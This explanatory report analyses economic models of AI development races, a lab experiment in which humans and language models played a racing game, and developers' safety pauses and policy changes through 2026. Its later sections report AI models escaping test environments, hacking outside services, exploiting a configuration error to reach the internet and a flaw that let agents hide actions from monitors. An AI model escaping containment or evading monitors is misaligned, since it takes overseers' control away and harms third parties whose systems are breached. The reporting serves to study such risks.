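Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When these states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. They are usually safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which even a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

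Whether better intelligence about rivals would make an AI race safer depends on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. It would help most if a state was overestimating its rival, because that state may be putting too much effort into performance and too little into safety. But a project can continue after the threat that started it has gone, as the Manhattan Project did. A model in which a particular rival is the only reason to hurry will therefore overstate how much good news about that rival would help.

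### Laggards and safer technology

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always wins, so the teams behind it affect the risk only by putting pressure on the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which a state that is behind can gamble and win. Two states gradually learn more about a technology. At each stage, they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the strongest version they can build. Stronger versions improve a state's chance of winning but raise the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

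The danger comes mainly from laggards that are fairly capable and strongly hostile. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind may win only by cheating. If hostility is high, the risk of disaster can fall when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take risks to win. If hostility is moderate, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

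Chinese developers might count as capable laggards, but the model would predict recklessness from them only if the Chinese government thought an American victory was nearly as bad as a shared disaster.

A safer technology can also make the race more dangerous, just as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster. In one example with low enmity, both states immediately deploy their strongest version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once the technology is safe enough, however, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

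### When would rules help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race in which developers must complete many steps. A careless developer finishes faster, but it may have an accident that wipes out all its gains. Developers earn a little at each step, and the first to finish wins a huge prize, which is shared if several finish together. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

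Suppose skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 60 percent chance of an accident. The table shows A's expected earnings, as a fraction of the prize, in the time a careful developer needs to finish. It excludes the small earnings along the way.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **A is careless** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If two careful developers share a prize worth 1, each gets 0.5. A careless developer facing a careful one has a 60 percent risk of an accident, but if it avoids one, it keeps the whole prize and can earn it 1.5 times as fast, so its expected payoff is 0.6. If both are careless, they share that amount and get 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being careless whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful. If the accident risk rises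 to 70 percent, a careless developer facing a careful one can expect only 0.45. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does better by being careful if the other is careful too.

Han and colleagues calculate when rules would be useful in such a race. If carelessness makes developers *s* times as fast, they are better off all being careful when the risk of an accident is above 1 − 1/*s*. But careful behaviour spreads on its own only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between the two, developers need rules to keep them from being careless, which would leave them all worse off. Above 78 percent, they are careful without rules. Below 33 percent, they gain more from speed than they lose in accidents, so Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm.

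That last conclusion depends on whose losses count. The calculation measures welfare by what the developers earn, and a 30 percent chance of disaster might be acceptable to them but not to people living nearby. The model also exaggerates the pressure to hurry, because it assumes a careful developer gets none of the final prize when its careless rival has an accident. In reality, the careful developer might then win.

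If the final prize is very far away, everyday earnings matter more, and developers are usually careful. When accidents are unlikely, they may be so careful that they end up worse off, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking then. In both short and long races, having more competitors widens the range of cases in which developers' own choices make them worse off.

All developers in that model compete with each other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates industries in which a few firms have many connections and most have only a few. Carelessness spreads much less there, and a regulator might therefore be able to influence the whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected firms.

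### Does it matter how many companies there are?

Dividing an industry among more companies can make it less careful even if its total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies in a more fragmented industry put a larger share of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

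If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. No single company can remove the danger by stopping, because it can't prevent the others from getting there. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, resource limits, binding commitments or a cautious public project could help in some circumstances.

### How much faster do companies go when they race?

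In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development and how much danger it adds. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three companies each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more powerful (capability research). When they race, they put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress speeds up because computing power doubles every six months and better AI helps with research. The companies need about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish, and most of the danger falls in those three months.

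Slowing down can reduce the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower company therefore knows more about safety by the time it builds its most dangerous systems. But it is also exposed to each dangerous system for longer, so a delay helps only if the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the longer exposure increases it.

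At racing speed, the total danger falls by 8.3 percentage points if all three companies take an extra month, but by only a third as much, about 2.75 points, if one company does. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when risks are small.

By delaying a month, that company loses about 2.75 percent of what it expects to gain. It loses 0.25 percent because its reward comes later, and 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the market. This loss equals the benefit of the delay, so the company has no reason to slow down.

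If all three companies waited together, none would lose ground to the others. Each would give up only the 0.25 percent for waiting and get the full 8.3 points of safety, so they would want to wait much longer.

Gan expresses the racing companies' stopping point as a formula. *N* companies stop slowing down when the value of one more month to the whole industry has fallen to

*N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *p*

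Here *r* is how much is lost by waiting a month for a reward, *k* is how strongly a month's head start affects a company's odds of winning, and *p* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, the formula gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule limited every company's speed at once, they would accept further delay until the value of a month had fallen to *r*, or 0.25 percent.

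### The prize and the harm to others

The racing companies go faster than they would under a common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals (the *hazard externality*). Gan removes each of these forces separately to measure its contribution. The table also includes a common rule that may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

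| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each ignores the harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

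The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 percent, but companies would spend almost nothing on capability research, and the takeoff period would last over four years longer. This is much closer to a moratorium than to a few extra months of testing. A 12-month delay would achieve less than half of that risk reduction.

If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk. If Gan first makes companies count all the harm they cause, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm will take a given risk for a third of the reward, so the prize has three times the effect.

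That average also depends on how dangerous AI is. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent and the hazard externality matters more. So the model does not support a simple claim that commercial rivalry causes most of the danger.

### Would it help if one company slowed down?

If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which Gan calculates is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, a modest cut by one company could even make its rivals speed up.

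A promise by all three to slow down would not hold without enforcement either, because each could gain by breaking it. Gan also expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the speed of the race unchanged, since it sets no speed limit.

The accord's audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Racing companies would use part of the extra safety to go faster, much like the states in the model by Stafford and colleagues. They would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none for customers.

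Adding companies also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five.

Publishing research could remove both forces. If every company immediately released its findings about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in any danger it created. Gan finds that they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because their teams learn only how skilled their rivals are, whereas Gan's companies get the research itself, which closes the gap between them. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

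### Where do Gan's numbers come from?

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model calculates how much slower they would go under other arrangements if those assumptions are right.

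The model's most important assumption is that AI becomes safer with time, as safety knowledge grows. Gan set the rate of that growth to match another AI Futures Project judgement, that strict regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. If safety knowledge did not grow, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even companies under a common rule would not slow down. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

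The calibration fails in several cases:

- **A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months.** However strong the contest is, companies would not settle on putting 50 percent into capability research. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff period to a year or less, they race even faster and put 95 percent into it.
- **A chance of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent.** Slowing down then brings so little benefit that companies would hurry at least as much without any prize.
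- **Weak regulation.** The model stops working if the strict regulation in the example would leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent.
- **Danger that comes mostly from having powerful systems in use.** It also fails if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from using them, and not from training new ones.

Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at only 5 to 10 percent. Those figures are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous, but they show that many researchers might reject the model's starting point.

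The common rule may not be best for society either, because it maximises the companies' combined gains without counting what customers lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

### What do the models take for granted?

Nearly all these models assume that safety precautions slow development, that a disaster harms everyone in the race, and that the first developer to finish gets a special reward.

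Safety work takes time and computing power, but some of it also makes AI more useful. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues objected that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. For example, an AI agent that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. If so, competition would encourage developers to be as careful as their products require, and the models of AI races would apply only to precautions beyond that level.

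A country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway cannot escape a shared disaster by holding back. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses this kind of reasoning to explain why the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary investment theory predicts that such uncertainty would make them wait. If both countries would suffer equally whoever caused the disaster, the fear of it may hardly affect their choice. That fear would matter much more if either country thought its own restraint could prevent the disaster.

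In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on the reward for being first. It would fall from 75 to 49 percent if a head start mattered half as much, and rise to 81 percent if it mattered twice as much. So far, leads in AI have been short and companies in second place have done well, which suggests that the present reward is modest. But developers who expect superintelligence may believe that the reward will soon be much larger, and their beliefs determine how fast they go.

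Sharing the prize could also reduce the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers a proposal for developers to promise part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose teams A, B and C from the earlier example pledged half the prize to good causes, and all three valued that donation at 60 percent of what the money would be worth to the winner. B would then mind losing less, and A could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64, which would cut the risk of disaster from 60 to 36 percent. However, a winner with a very powerful AI might be able to break its promise without fear of the courts.

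### What if safety helps a product sell?

Competition can make developers more careful if customers prefer safe products. In Han and colleagues' model, for example, when customers find out that a developer has been careless, they do not use its product, and the developer earns nothing in that round.

In their main example, the market is worth 4 in each round, being careful costs 1, and a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast. If customers never find out, a developer with a careful rival earns 2.4 a round by being careless and only 1 by being careful. But if customers find out 60 percent of the time, being careless earns it an average of only 0.96. Being careful also earns it more when its rival is careless, because it gets the whole market whenever customers catch the rival. Being careful is then more profitable whatever the rival does, even without counting the risk of an accident.

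The threat of losing customers works well against carelessness in ordinary competition, where developers depend on selling a product every year. In a race for one enormous prize, careless developers may be willing to lose some customers because, in the model, they can still win the prize. A company that expected to build superintelligence soon might care very little about next year's sales.

Customers also have to be able to recognise safety for competition to reward it. They will probably notice if a chatbot invents facts or an agent deletes their files, but they cannot easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down or help someone else make a weapon. A business choosing an AI model also has much more reason to pay for protection against its own losses than against harm to strangers. Competition could therefore make products more reliable while developers neglect precautions against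 rarer and much larger disasters.

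## Has competition made developers less careful in practice?

Researchers have studied racing in laboratory games, where they can set the rules, but the players do not run AI companies. The companies' record since 2022 is more relevant, although nobody can observe how they would have acted without rivals.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which strangers played in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

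The company that got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and if companies tied, they shared the points. But a winner that had made Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk of a setback.

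Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict behaviour in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions, and those with a greater taste for risk chose it no more often than the rest. The researchers then added the version with a 10 percent maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

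The rules help explain why the risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A single Unsafe choice would put that player half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 percent risk, so the player would earn about 99 points on average. A player facing a careful rival could therefore gain a lot from a little carelessness, whatever the maximum risk.

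### Did falling behind make players careless?

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data instead of testing a prediction made beforehand. Anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance, so exploratory results are best treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 choices. In one of its simpler versions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would do so about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

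The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both sides had just played Safe, but this result was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to choose it less often. In the kind of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fell just short of statistical significance.

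The rules also gave players who were behind an unusually good reason to gamble. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who chose Unsafe and still lost faced no penalty. In a real AI race, a laggard that caused a disaster might suffer along with everyone else.

The experiment also had no comparison group of players who developed the same technology without a rival. It can therefore show how people respond to a rival's moves, but not how much carelessness the rivalry caused. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation.

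### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 both researchers joined a larger team that had language models play the same game against each other and compared them with the human players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The table shows how often the models and the humans chose Unsafe at the three levels of maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

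| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

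People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 typical patterns of play. Human players showed all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as the humans but hardly reacted to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. A researcher who used it as a stand-in for people would get about the right average but miss how people respond to a rival.

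The models' instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive avoided risk and others that the executive sought it. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For the two GPT models in the table, this effect was far larger than that of changing the maximum risk. If companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, the agents' caution may depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

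The team also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 83 and 87 percent of the time. These results do not fit the simple prediction that more competitors mean less care, but they are a poor test of it because adding players also changed the payoffs.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on only one model, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They call all their findings exploratory.

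### Hurried launches and shorter tests

The best-known example of companies hurrying is the release of the first popular chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within a day of each other in February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." Google's chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement for it. Microsoft's chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions.

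Competition clearly influenced the timing of these launches, because Google and Microsoft were responding to a rival's success. But the damage was mostly embarrassment. OpenAI was also more patient with GPT-4, which it released that March. It gave testers six months to examine the model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

By April 2025 OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups much less time than before to look for dangers in new models, according to the Financial Times. They had just days, sometimes less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that the tests had fewer resources and had become less thorough. One current tester called the approach "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)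 and many other articles repeated the claim, but all relied on the Financial Times.

When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI pointed to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it had updated four days after the report appeared. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

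This could justify some of the reduction. A company making small changes to a model it has already tested needs less time than one releasing a completely new model, and software can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But more frequent releases may result from competition, and automation does not explain why testers considered their work less thorough.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

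OpenAI's updated framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

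The clause has a reasonable basis. If criminals can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, OpenAI makes the public little safer by withholding a similar one. But a second dangerous system could still add to the danger, for instance if it were cheaper or easier to use, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the increase was meaningful. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lead the others to lower their standards towards its own, although not below them.

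Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Its framework now covered only dangers that met five criteria, including that the harm was severe and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not give competition as the reason for the change.

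Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Since 2023 the policy had set out the safeguards Anthropic needed before its models reached each new level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would stop developing and releasing models until they were.

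Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept in the July 2026 version.

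This is the most direct evidence from companies, because a developer known for caution said that competition had changed its policy. But blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse for breaking a promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an improvement that would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the policy does include regular risk reports and outside reviews. Dropping the commitment also did not rule out a pause, as Anthropic showed later that year.

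### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

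OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also cut off many research projects from the internet, and some could not resume until they met stricter security rules. The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

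During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the pause delayed its most important product by a few weeks at most.

The new precautions may burden OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now has automated systems watch for dangerous behaviour whenever its more capable models use tools during this kind of training or testing. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models. Before the Hugging Face attack, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest, perhaps to save time and computing power or because it underestimated the danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

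A second pause followed within weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

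Outsiders have checked only part of this. On 22 October METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

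The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests. This was a bigger sacrifice than pausing for 11 days, but OpenAI might have held back such an unreliable product even if it cared only about its customers.

### Delays at Meta and Anthropic

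Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to regulate itself.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In late November it announced a longer delay. It had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, as a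 precaution against recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the six-week delay was proactive and not a response to a particular danger. That makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents the company could hardly ignore. The delay is also long by the industry's standards. Leading models typically keep first place for only about seven weeks, so a company that delays its next model by six weeks could lose a lead it would otherwise have held.

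In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but objects that it is still racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race too. Both can be right, since a company can develop AI more slowly than it could and still put pressure on its rivals.

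In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Why the cause is hard to establish

A company that pauses may still be less careful than it would be without rivals, and one that hurries might have hurried anyway. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare AI companies that have close rivals with similar companies that have none. They can't, because every leading developer has had strong competitors since at least 2023.

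Comparing the same company at different times does not solve the problem either. OpenAI faced more competition in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4, but it also had better automated tests and more experience, and it released models more often. By 2026 competition was at least as strong, yet OpenAI paused twice. The main change was that its models could now break into other companies' systems. Developers may therefore be taking many more precautions than they did in 2023, but the risks may be growing faster than the precautions.

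Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which look better if they blame rivals for a dropped safeguard or credit caution for a late product. A developer might actually delay a model because it performs badly or because chips are scarce, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. The Financial Times had sources inside OpenAI's testing process, but they were anonymous, and people who test for dangers may naturally want more time.

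Developers would have a financial reason to hurry even without rivals, because a monopolist would also lose revenue for every month it kept a finished model off the market. Anthropic has also had public shareholders to satisfy since it joined the stock market on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published his essay. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to about $1.3 trillion.

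Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might sue. The law is another reason, and OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to show how its safety practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. A precaution that a company takes because the law requires it is little evidence of how the company would respond to competition alone.

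Competition can even encourage caution when companies compete for staff. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about the technology.

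Researchers could learn more by comparing releases from the same company. If OpenAI regularly spent less time testing a model when a rival had just launched a better one, competition would be the most likely explanation, especially if the OpenAI models being compared were similarly dangerous. Researchers would need to know when each round of testing began, how much work it involved and when the company first planned to release the model.

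## Does competition justify delay or forbid it?

Suppose a company or country could make its AI safer by slowing down, but its rivals would continue at full speed. Opponents of delay say the company or country should keep going, because stopping would only let someone else win. Supporters reply that nobody should rush to win a race when winning may be fatal. The answer depends largely on whether the delay would last a few months or several years.

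### The case against slowing down alone

A developer that slows down may lose to one that is less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case about China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic gains if customers distrust its Chinese competitors, but the DeepSeek result comes from a government body. Both findings concern misuse, so they don't show which country's developers are more likely to lose control of a system.

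A rival could be careful and still be hostile. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and fears that AI could do this work on a far larger scale.

The delay might also achieve nothing. If a rival builds an equally dangerous system at the same time, the public faces the same danger from a different company. And if the technology turns out well, a delay postpones its benefits, such as new medicines.

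These objections partly conflict. If a rival will build the same system just as soon, the medicines that system makes possible will arrive just as soon. A company therefore can't claim both that its delay would change nothing and that it would deprive the world of cures. The objections are more consistent if the rival is slower, more dangerous or less willing to share.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer that races has an 80 percent chance of winning, with a 20 percent risk of disaster whoever wins. If it slows down, its chance of winning falls to 50 percent, and the risk of disaster if it wins falls to 10 percent. To the developer, a disaster is worth 0, its own safe victory 1, and its rival's safe victory *v*. In the terms of the race models, *v* is 1 minus enmity.

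Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), or 0.64 + 0.16*v*. The value of slowing down depends on what happens to the rival's risk:

- **The delay makes everyone safer**, perhaps because the developer shares what it learns. The risk is then 10 percent whoever wins, and slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), or 0.45 + 0.45*v*. This beats racing if *v* is above about 0.66.
- **The rival's risk stays at 20 percent.** Slowing down is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8*v*, or 0.45 + 0.4*v*. This beats racing only if *v* is above about 0.79.

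A developer that values its rival's safe victory at 70 percent of its own should therefore slow down in the first case and race in the second. The next table starts from the second case and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Slowing down is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.79 |
| Slowing down removes the developer's own risk completely | 0.58 |
| Slowing down leaves it a 60 percent chance of winning | 0.63 |
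| Slowing down leaves it a 70 percent chance of winning | 0.13 |
| The rival's risk is 10 percent | 0.70 |
| The rival's risk is 40 percent | Never, unless it prefers the rival to win |

Whether a delay is justified depends most on how much it reduces the developer's chance of winning. Keeping most of that chance does more to justify a delay than even perfect safety. If the delay lowers the chance only from 80 to 72 percent, the developer should slow down even if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. A short delay by a clear leader is therefore much easier to defend than a long one by a company that is barely ahead.

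But if a rival is so reckless that its risk of causing a disaster is above about 37 percent, slowing down makes a disaster more likely overall, so even a developer that does not care who wins should race.

*v* is a moral and political judgement that no calculation can supply. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He therefore valued even a victory for Hitler above 0.

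### When winning may be worthless

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let its first owner overpower any army, racing towards it is extremely dangerous.

A leap in AI sudden enough to let one country defeat every other army would leave little time to find out whether the methods that controlled weaker systems still worked. A system that powerful could also defeat its owner's army, so losing control of it would be catastrophic.

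A race could also help the rival or provoke it. If Chinese spies can steal an American project's research, China can keep up with little effort, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project. If they can't, China has more reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

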